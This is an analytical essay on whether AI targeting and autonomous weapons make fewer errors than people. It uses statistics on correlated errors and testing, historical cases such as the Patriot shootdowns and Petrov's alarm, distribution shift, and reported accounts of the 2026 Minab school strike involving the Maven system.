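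Researchers could test the effect of such systems by comparing civilian deaths before and after an army adopts one. Shabibi did this for Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the software reduced it. But the number of strikes in which Maven played a part is still classified, and the rules for approving attacks or the intensity of the fighting may also have changed. The increase doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths, but it does count against any claim that Maven has a record of preventing them.

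An army can keep extra strikes from offsetting a lower error rate by deciding how many attacks it needs before it sees how many targets the machine can supply. If it planned 50 strikes and made only those 50, cutting the error rate from 10 to 4 per cent would reduce the number of wrong targets from five to two.

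## Rare and very large errors

A tail error is a rare error that does far more harm than a typical one. Two decision-makers can make the same number of errors on average and still differ greatly on their worst days. One might hit a wrong target or two in every operation, while the other hits none for months and then a hundred in an afternoon. An average error rate therefore cannot establish the second premise of the argument from accuracy, that the machine's errors are no worse than people's in kind or size.

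### When errors come together

Unlike a soldier's mistake, a program's mistake in identifying a pipe recurs on every drone that runs the program. Such errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together because they share a cause.

Let *n* be the number of decisions, *p* the chance that each is wrong and *r* the correlation between any two errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always occur together. The average number of errors is *np* whatever the correlation, but the spread around that average depends on *r*. Each decision adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds *rp*(1 − *p*), so the variance is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. Its square root is the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average.

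| Who decides in 1,000 engagements | Error rate | Correlation | Average errors | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who err independently | 4% | 0 | 40 | 6 | Practically none |
| People who share a few causes of error | 4% | 0.01 | 40 | 21 | About 1% |
| One model used everywhere | 2% | 0.1 | 20 | 44 | About 5.5% |

For the two correlated cases, the figures in the last column are based on a beta-binomial distribution, in which the error rate varies from one operation to the next. The model makes no errors in 42 per cent of operations and no more than 40 in about 85 per cent. But in about one operation in eighteen it makes more than 100, averaging about 170, and these operations account for nearly half of all its errors. A commander who had seen only a few operations would probably think the model much safer than it is.

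More engagements do not solve this. Over 10,000 engagements, the error rate of people judging independently would usually be within about 0.2 percentage points of 4 per cent, while the model's would still have a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and people are not fully independent either. They attend the same training, obey the same orders and hear the same reports, which may be why three sources misled Ray Ramos at once. In the middle row of the table, a correlation of just 0.01 more than triples the spread of people's errors. The case against the machine therefore depends on its errors being more correlated than those of the people it replaces. That is likely if one program replaces thousands of soldiers, but less likely if it replaces a single headquarters that assigns targets to all of them.

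### How much testing a rare failure takes

A system that fails with probability *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That probability falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* failure-free trials, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 engagements, they need about 30,000 failure-free trials. If the weapon fails once, they need about 47,000 trials in all.

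Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death.

Both figures assume that the trials are independent. Under the assumptions in the table, a model that errs 2 per cent of the time on average completes 1,000 engagements without an error in 42 per cent of operations. If its errors were independent, the chance would be about one in 600 million. Testers who ran 1,000 trials of this model under one set of conditions could easily see no errors, apply the rule and conclude that the error rate was below 0.3 per cent. For estimating an average, 30,000 trials with a correlation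 of 0.1 provide only about as much information as ten independent ones. The remedy is to vary the conditions, because a thousand trials in each of thirty very different places would provide much more information than 30,000 on one range.

No army has put its human crews through 30,000 trials either, so it would be unfair to demand this only of machines. But human crews are less likely than machines to all share the same hidden weakness, so such a weakness poses less risk to an army that relies on many crews.

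### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in Iraq, in the best-documented case of a highly automated weapon killing the wrong people. The human checks on the weapon failed in a different way in each incident.

In the first accident, the system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have corrected the error, but it did not work. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, wrote that this identification system had also performed poorly in many exercises. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen on the jet.

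Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that they could check again before any launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how this precaution failed. About a week later, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

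Engineers had known about some of these weaknesses for years. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and missiles. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and trainers did not teach crews about it. Instead, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question, which left them unable to catch its errors.

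The Patriot system's friendly-fire rate depends on the denominator. Patriot batteries made 11 engagements, and two (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could cause a shootdown. Testers would have needed three million trials without a failure to show beforehand that the failure rate was below one in a million observations.

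The other nine engagements support the use of automation, because Patriot almost certainly stopped every Iraqi ballistic missile that threatened the areas it was defending. Hawley, an army psychologist who became less optimistic about automation over decades of working with the system, accepts that such engagements are too fast and complex for people to control directly. He objects that, with the skies full of friendly aircraft, the army used an automatic mode adapted from a system designed for nuclear war.

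People did stop the accidents after the second one. The US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific permission. Getting permission might have taken too long to stop another ballistic missile, but none came.

### The Vincennes and the missile warning of 1983

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. The ship's captain, whose crew were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire.

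In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data. But a crew member picked up a military transponder signal, possibly from another aircraft, and labelled the airliner an F-14 fighter. Shortly before the captain fired, another crew member reported that the airliner was descending, which the recorded data did not support. The displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the chairman recommended finding a way to add this.

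A machine that used its own altitude data would not have made the second mistake, but it is much less clear whether it would have held fire. The chairman thought that neither mistake had decided the outcome, because the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile anyway. He was assessing his own armed forces, so he had reason to be lenient. But if he was right, software written to follow the same rules could have fired on the airliner even with every instrument reading correct. He also wrote that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft and that people had to do that. This is hard to reconcile with the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of a civilian plane.

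On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation and told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, and Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

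This was a broken-leg case, in which a person used a fact that the software ignored. It is weaker evidence for human judgment in general, because engineers could have programmed the system to treat a report of five missiles with suspicion, and because people remember an officer who was right to doubt a warning better than officers who were wrong to doubt one.

Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war on his own. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the steps that remained between the alarm and a launch. Higher command centres would have had to assess the alarm, and the political and military leaders would have had to agree on a preliminary command that made a launch physically possible. The General Staff would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone gave the launch order. Petrov's judgment mattered,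 but under this procedure several people could be wrong without starting a war.

### Runaway failure

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argues that the main danger of an autonomous weapon is its "damage potential", the harm it can do before somebody stops it. This depends on the size of the warhead, how many shots the weapon carries, how fast it fires, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. For a fleet, it also depends on how many copies are in use, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre compares such weapons to a runaway gun, a faulty machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger (reported in Common Dreams, 2021).

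He considers what the same flaw would do in different weapons that destroy enemy radars. An ordinary anti-radar missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen, so it has little opportunity to find a wrong one. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but it destroys itself on the first target it attacks. A drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval could go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each attack, they could stop the drone after its first mistake.

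Suppose 200 such drones carry four missiles each and share a flaw that makes each one hit a wrong target every 15 minutes. If commanders take an hour to notice, the drones hit 800 wrong targets. With one missile each, they could hit at most 200. If the army also flew only 20 at a time, they could hit at most 20. Limits like these cap the harm from a flaw, although they don't make the software more accurate.

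Scharre grants that people also make terrible mistakes, but he argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time. He therefore values a human operator as a fail-safe who may not prevent a system's first error but can stop the system from repeating it many times.

Scharre's argument depends on somebody finding out about the first error. In Iraq the allies soon knew that they had lost aircraft. When a drone kills a farmer whom the software has classed as a combatant, the army may record a success and never look for a flaw. The flaw could then go uncorrected for the whole war, even if a person approved each attack. The argument is therefore weaker for attacks on civilians whose deaths nobody investigates than for attacks on friendly forces.

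Copying also has an advantage that he gives less weight. Once engineers find a flaw, they can correct it in every weapon at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But an enemy has good reason to find the flaw first. A situation that would arise by chance once in 10,000 engagements may arise every day if they have learned how to create it.

Opposing sides' machines could also react to each other faster than people can follow. In May 2010, automated trading helped send the Dow Jones share index down nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Stock exchanges now suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but Foreign Policy (2018) points out that battlefields have no such safeguard and warns of a "flash war".

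### Perrow's normal accidents

Scharre takes much of his argument from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* explains why some systems keep having accidents even when competent people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to work out what is happening. A system with both features will eventually have a serious accident, although each failure behind it may be trivial.

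His standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one.

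The second Patriot accident fits this pattern. Interference, a false track, an ambiguous order and a forgotten setting combined within a short time. Commanders had added the standby procedure for safety, but it interacted badly with these other factors. A human veto over a weapon can similarly create new ways to fail if the operator does not know what the machine will do next.

Perrow's theory is a reason to expect accidents, but it can't be used to predict how often they will happen. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet they seldom crash. An "inevitable" accident could happen once a year or once in a thousand years, and the difference matters when an army compares a weapon with soldiers, who also kill the wrong people. The theory is more useful as a reason to design systems with time to intervene and parts that can fail without bringing down the rest.

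In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) applies a similar idea to decisions about whether to go to war. He argues that systems optimised for expected conditions are brittle, and compares them with the supply chains that broke down during the Covid-19 pandemic. He would deliberately keep some inefficiency so that people have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations.

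### Is it worth more deaths to avoid a disaster?

Suppose that each error in the first table kills one civilian. The independent people then kill about 40 civilians in every operation. The model kills 20 on average, but occasionally well over 100. Should an army accept an average of about 20 more deaths per operation to avoid the occasional operation that kills well over 100?

The argument against doing so is that each death is as bad for the person who dies whether it happens alone or alongside 150 others. A farmer who does not know which operation will reach his village is half as likely to die if the army uses the model. Over 100 operations, the army would kill about 4,000 civilians if it relied on people and about 2,000, give or take 450, if it used the model, as long as one bad operation does not make the next more likely to be bad.

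Someone who wants to avoid disasters must therefore give large ones extra weight, for example by counting harm as the square of the number of deaths. The average harm is then about 1,640 for the people and about 2,380 for the model, so the people do better. But this rule treats the hundredth death in an operation as 199 times as bad as the first, which would be hard to explain to the family of someone who was the only person killed.

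A better reason to fear rare, very large errors is that they can cause harm beyond the immediate deaths. A massacre can destroy a whole community, including the relatives and neighbours who would have cared for the survivors. It can also provoke revenge or bring another country into the war. Because these are also harms to people, an army should count them in the total harm, without a special rule for large errors.

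The other reason is that nobody can estimate the average number of deaths without knowing how often very large errors happen and how many people they kill. Suppose the model also has an undiscovered flaw that kills 10,000 people in one operation in 500. This adds an average of 20 deaths per operation, which wipes out the model's advantage. To rule out a flaw that common, testers would need about 1,500 independent operations in which it never appeared. An army with records of only 50 operations cannot know that the model kills fewer people on average, so refusing to use it may not lead to more deaths.

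That argument could justify rejecting almost any new technology, because anyone can imagine an undiscovered flaw. It is persuasive only if there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen. A rifle with a faulty sight could not kill 10,000 people by mistake, but thousands of armed drones running the same software might.

The army can often reduce the chance of a very large number of errors and keep most of the gain. Suppose it divided the 1,000 engagements equally among ten models with unrelated flaws, and each model had the same error rate and the same correlation between its errors as before. The average would still be 20 errors, but the standard deviation would fall from 44 to about 15. Completely unrelated flaws would be hard to achieve because developers often use similar data and methods, and ten models cost more to build and test than one. The army could also introduce the weapon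 slowly, limit how many are active at once and investigate the first strikes before allowing more. Meanwhile, it would keep some of its less accurate human shooters, so some people would die who would have survived if the model had been used.

### Nuclear launch

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people within hours, and no number of good decisions afterward could make up for it. If a mistaken launch would kill 100 million people, a one-in-a-million chance of launching by mistake at each alarm still means 100 expected deaths per alarm. Showing that a machine was even that reliable would take three million independent alarms without a failure.

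Accuracy is also a useless measure for systems that assess warnings of nuclear missile attack. Every such warning so far has been false, so a machine that dismissed all of them would have a perfect record, but it would also dismiss a real attack. Engineers can simulate attacks, but they have no real ones to check the simulations against. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) adds that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment is correct.

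There is a serious argument for automatic retaliation. If an enemy believes it can prevent a response by killing a country's leaders, it may be tempted to strike first, and the leaders may feel pressure to launch before they are sure of an attack. A machine that would certainly retaliate removes both incentives. Podvig reports that in the 1980s Soviet officials discussed an automatic mode, often known as the Dead Hand, that they could switch on in a crisis after warning the other side. Too few Soviet leaders supported the idea, and the Soviet Union never operated its forces that way.

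The Soviet Union relied instead on weapons that could survive an attack. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country in that position can wait, so it gains little from a machine that decides faster. Better sensors and software could still help it recognise false alarms without having authority to launch anything. Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but no amount of testing could have shown that they had succeeded.

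## When conditions differ from those of the test

The third premise of the argument from accuracy is that the advantage testers measured will hold where the army uses the machine. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers built or tested a system and those in which people use it, can make that premise false. Some difference is unavoidable because nobody can test a weapon in the conditions of a future war.

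### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be what the sensors record about a person or object, and *y* whether it is a lawful target.

The inputs may change. A system that learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in deserts may have to find them in snow. A tank in snow is still a tank, so the true relation between the picture *x* and the label *y* is the same. But the system learned that relation only for the kinds of *x* in its training pictures.

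The base rate may change. When fighters leave a town and families return, combatants and civilians each look as they did before, but a smaller share of the people on the street are combatants. An army that knows the new base rate can correct for this. Suppose a system trained on equal numbers of combatants and civilians gives a man a 90 per cent chance of being a combatant, which is odds of 9 to 1. If one person in a hundred in the town is a combatant, the odds before the system assesses him are 1 to 99, not the 1 to 1 of the training data. Multiplying 9 to 1 by 1 to 99 gives 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8 per cent.

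The meaning of a sign may also change. During a siege, perhaps only fighters drive at night at first. When the shelling gets worse, families drive at night too, because it is the safest time to escape. The same *x* now goes with a different probability of *y*. The army can't tell from old data how much the probability has changed, so it needs new cases in which it knows the true value of *y*.

### How a lead on the test becomes a deficit

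Suppose a machine errs in 2 per cent of familiar cases and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones, while soldiers err in 6 per cent and 12 per cent. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, the machine's error rate is 0.02 + 0.28*u* and the soldiers' is 0.06 + 0.06*u*.

| Share of unfamiliar cases | Machine's error rate | Soldiers' error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| 18% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
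| 30% | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 16.0% | 9.0% |

The machine loses its lead once about 18 per cent of cases are unfamiliar. This break-even share is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the machine's lead on familiar cases (4 points here) and *b* is its deficit on unfamiliar ones (18 points). Even if the machine made no errors on familiar cases, the share would rise only to 25 per cent.

A test with only familiar cases gives the result in the first row of the table, where the machine makes a third as many errors as the soldiers.

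### Declines that people have measured

The best-known military figures date from 2024 and are now out of date. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarizes Bloomberg's report that in tests Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. The training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and Bloomberg put the system's accuracy in snow below 30 per cent. Judging how much of that drop was due to the system's own weakness would require the analysts' score on the same snowy images.

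Maven scored higher in its first combat trials, which began in December 2017. Its algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The tests probably differed in their objects, sensors and terrain, so the lower figure from six years later doesn't mean Maven got worse, and neither figure describes the system in general.

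More recent claims come without numbers. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has built image-recognition models for Maven, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists work on improving them to "meet or exceed" human performance among the programme's successes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports dramatic improvement since 2024. Neither gives an accuracy rate for snow, forest or city streets. The military may not have kept the records it would need to calculate one from real operations. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that a US official credited AI with helping to find targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024, but that Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, later said it "did not know" whether AI had been involved.

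In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model that the software company Epic supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. The model scores patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By the company's figures, a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model missed two thirds of the 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than different patients, but either way, a hospital that trusted the company's figures would have overestimated the model's accuracy.

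Accuracy can also decline simply because time passes. Daniel Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models*, trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from medicine, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. The models deteriorated in 91 per cent of cases. Some deteriorated gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly, which is worse for a user who relies on a recent test score.

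### An enemy who chooses the conditions

In the table above, the share of unfamiliar cases depends on chance. In war an enemy can raise it deliberately by disguising its tanks, whereas patients don't alter their blood tests to fool a hospital. An enemy who learns which disguise works can push the share towards 100 per cent, at which point the machine errs in 30 per cent of cases and the soldiers in 12 per cent.

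Pierson (2026) warns in *Sensing the Threat* that models trained on a fixed set of data can quickly become obsolete, because adversaries modify their equipment and practise deception. The problem is worst in targeting. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing a target may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, and such detailed labels go out of date. Secrecy rules also routinely keep developers from the images they need to retrain a model. Pierson, a former director of analysis at NGA, still wants the US military to use far more computer vision. She considers the technology mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption.

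In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre recounts a trial in which eight US Marines tried to approach a detection system that engineers had spent days training on people walking. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them. A human sentry would have noticed a moving box. The Marines invented these tricks on the spot and had far less at stake than a soldier who will die if the machine detects him.

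Exercises are a weak substitute for a real enemy. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps refined Maven in a series of exercises that began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. A practice target has no crew trying to survive, so even a demanding exercise can leave out tricks that an enemy would find.

Deception by fighters can also cause the system to misjudge more civilians. If fighters start wearing civilian clothes, the army may retrain its system to treat such clothes as weaker evidence that a man is harmless. The system will then flag more harmless men who have nothing else to wear.

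Dummy tanks and camouflage also fool people, and armies used both long before AI. But one disguise can fool every copy of a model, even if it might fool only some human sentries.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, operated openly. Its building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the school and the base at some point from 2013 to 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The school also had its own website, as Reuters reported in *Bombed Iranian girls' school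 had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US and Israeli war against Iran, the school's staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children. Some parents were waiting at the school when the attack destroyed the building. AP (2026), which reconstructed the morning from interviews, videos and satellite images, could not determine how many munitions hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission later put the number at two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

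The counts of the dead differ. The prosecutor's figure below comes from Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

| Who counted | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, a monitoring group | 157 identified, up to 168 in all | 123 identified |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most of them |
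| Iranian officials, early March | At least 175 | Most of them |

Airwars spent months matching names to victims, so its figure of 157 is the firmest minimum. State media figures are less certain, partly because news organisations have reported them inconsistently. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives them as 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.

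The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base beside it, and no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. But President Trump has said he does not think the United States did it, and his administration has not formally accepted responsibility. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact, though the US government rejects the mission's findings. If the mission is right, the missile hit its intended target, and the military was wrong about what was there.

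### The record that nobody corrected

Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, many of them describing an investigation that the Pentagon had not published by late October.

The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Officials told The New York Times in March that the database still labeled the school as a military target, and that officers at Central Command used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The officers should have checked the data against recent imagery, but investigators did not yet know why nobody had.

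An analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years late. An official gave AP a similar account of the discovery and said the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school. Senator Kaine's office complained in a letter that the military kept revalidating the building as a target.

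Two further safeguards reportedly failed. CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings that some of the intelligence on Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The Pentagon had also cut the office that helped keep its lists of protected sites current. A former branch chief there told AP that the cuts stopped this work, and that people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

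American procedure requires people to vet and approve every target, usually up to the level of a three-star commander. The Washington Post could not establish who had approved this one. The former general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry. It is also unclear whether commanders requested an optional check of the underlying intelligence. In *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, said that relying on outdated imagery was common, but that targeters should treat the first intelligence they receive as only a start.

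### Human error or too much trust in AI?

The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, recognises objects in pictures. According to CSIS, it also combines many sources of data on one map (179 in Central Command's version in 2024) and helps officers choose targets and weapons. Anthropic's language model Claude was one of its components. The Washington Post reported that Maven had suggested and ranked targets for the Iran campaign, but it did not establish that Maven had suggested the school.

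In March, most accounts blamed people. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to a common kind of human error in war. Albergotti (2026), citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base was probably on a list analysts had built over decades. According to the article, AI would have been less likely to make the error because it could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school online. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also treats the faulty historical data as a human error.

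In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for the software. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the site as a Guard facility, and that Maven then included it in its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes's summary of the investigation, the system cut some of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Another summary, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), lists heavy reliance on AI as one of several failures, along with outdated intelligence, a wrong classification and too little time. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

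Both accounts could be right. The March reports mainly explain how a school came to be on a list of targets, and Bloomberg's helps to explain why it stayed there after so many people had a chance to question it. People let the record go out of date and may then have trusted it more because Maven presented it as a recommendation. But each account depends on anonymous sources, some of whom may have had reason to protect their own agency or a program they had backed.

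Outdated data can cause deaths even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA, using old maps, had mistaken it for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times reports that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. Maven may have made such assumptions more dangerous by increasing the number of targets. CSIS estimates that the 1,000 or more targets struck in the first 24 hours were ten times what had been possible before Maven, and Defense One (2026) argues that targets were selected faster than people could validate them.

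The documents that could settle the matter are still secret. An outside officer submitted the Pentagon's investigation to Central Command in April, but in October Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Outsiders do not know what Maven displayed about the school, how long anyone looked at it, or whether a person saw the warnings attached to that entry.

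If the reported facts are right, the meaning of the coordinates had shifted from a naval building to a school. By Bloomberg's account, Maven worked from an outdated record, and nobody reports that it misread an image. A test of how well it recognises vehicles would therefore not have revealed the danger.

### Using more AI to check the data

The US military responded to the strike by giving AI more to do. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also added more public information and strengthened its reviews before strikes.

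Checking the buildings on a target list is a much safer job for a machine than choosing targets. A program that looked up every building might well have found a school with its own website, and a false alarm would only waste an analyst's time. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases. In 2019 the right information was in one system and the wrong information in another. A warning in Maven could likewise leave the error in place unless somebody has to resolve it before the attack goes ahead.

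### People also fail in new conditions

A defender of the machine can fairly reply that people failed at Minab, and in Belgrade before that. Soldiers do better in the table near the start of this section only because their error rate is assumed to rise from 6 to 12 per cent in unfamiliar cases. If it rose to 35 per cent instead, the machine would do better whatever the share of unfamiliar cases.

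People may cope better. Someone who has never seen a tank in snow still knows how snow changes the shape of things. She can notice that something is odd even if she can't identify it, and she can ask a colleague. But she can only do this if she looks carefully. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the Minab target was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the sports field and the new entrances were already there. The reviewers may have had this evidence in front of them and still seen a naval base because the site was listed as one in the file.

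Unfamiliar conditions are a reason to test people and automated systems under the same changes, including snow, disguises and outdated files, before deciding which stays accurate. They don't justify preferring people by default.

### Declining to decide

Engineers can give a machine an alarm that detects unfamiliar cases, so that it passes them to a person or holds fire instead of judging them itself. The table below assumes that 300 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar and that the error rates are those in the earlier table. In the last two rows, the alarm also sends a tenth of the familiar cases to soldiers by mistake.

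| Who decides | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 104 |
| Soldiers alone | 78 |
| Machine, with soldiers taking every unfamiliar case | 50 |
| The same, if the alarm detects two thirds of unfamiliar cases | 71 |
| The same, if the alarm detects half of them | 80 |

If the alarm identifies unfamiliar cases perfectly, the machine and the soldiers together make far fewer errors than either would alone. But if it misses half of those cases, the army would do slightly better to leave every decision to its soldiers.

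One kind of alarm measures how far a new input lies from the examples in the training data. Another runs several models and treats disagreement among them as a sign of trouble. Both may detect snow, but they are much less useful for detecting a changed base rate or a changed meaning, because each case can look ordinary. For example, no such program would flag an entry for a naval facility at the address of a naval base.

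A simpler alarm that shows how old the information is would have applied at Minab. According to CNN, the military had one. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that warnings to recheck old intelligence were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Commanders could dismiss them, and reportedly did. The remedy is to make outdated targets drop off the list by default until somebody has checked them against new images.

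The time this takes would be manageable for fixed sites. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The Israeli army has said that the two militaries spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war. A missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes is a harder case, though intelligence on such targets is usually fresh.

### Limits and repeated tests

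An army can also restrict a weapon to conditions like those of its tests. It might allow the weapon to attack only warships, in one stretch of open sea, for six hours. This reduces the share of unfamiliar cases without requiring the machine to recognise them. It works only if people know beforehand which conditions matter, and an army that is losing will want to relax the limits. A boundary on the map would not have saved the school either, since it stood exactly where the coordinates said, though an expiry date on the information might have.

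Retesting is the remedy for decay, but each test covers only the version and conditions tested. By the 3/*n* rule, testers need about 300 error-free trials to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent. To show this for each of ten combinations of terrain and weather, they need 3,000 trials. If engineers retrain the model every month to keep up with the enemy, testers need 36,000 trials a year. In 2025 MeriTalk reported that NGA had set formal criteria for evaluating image-analysis models and had so far accredited two.

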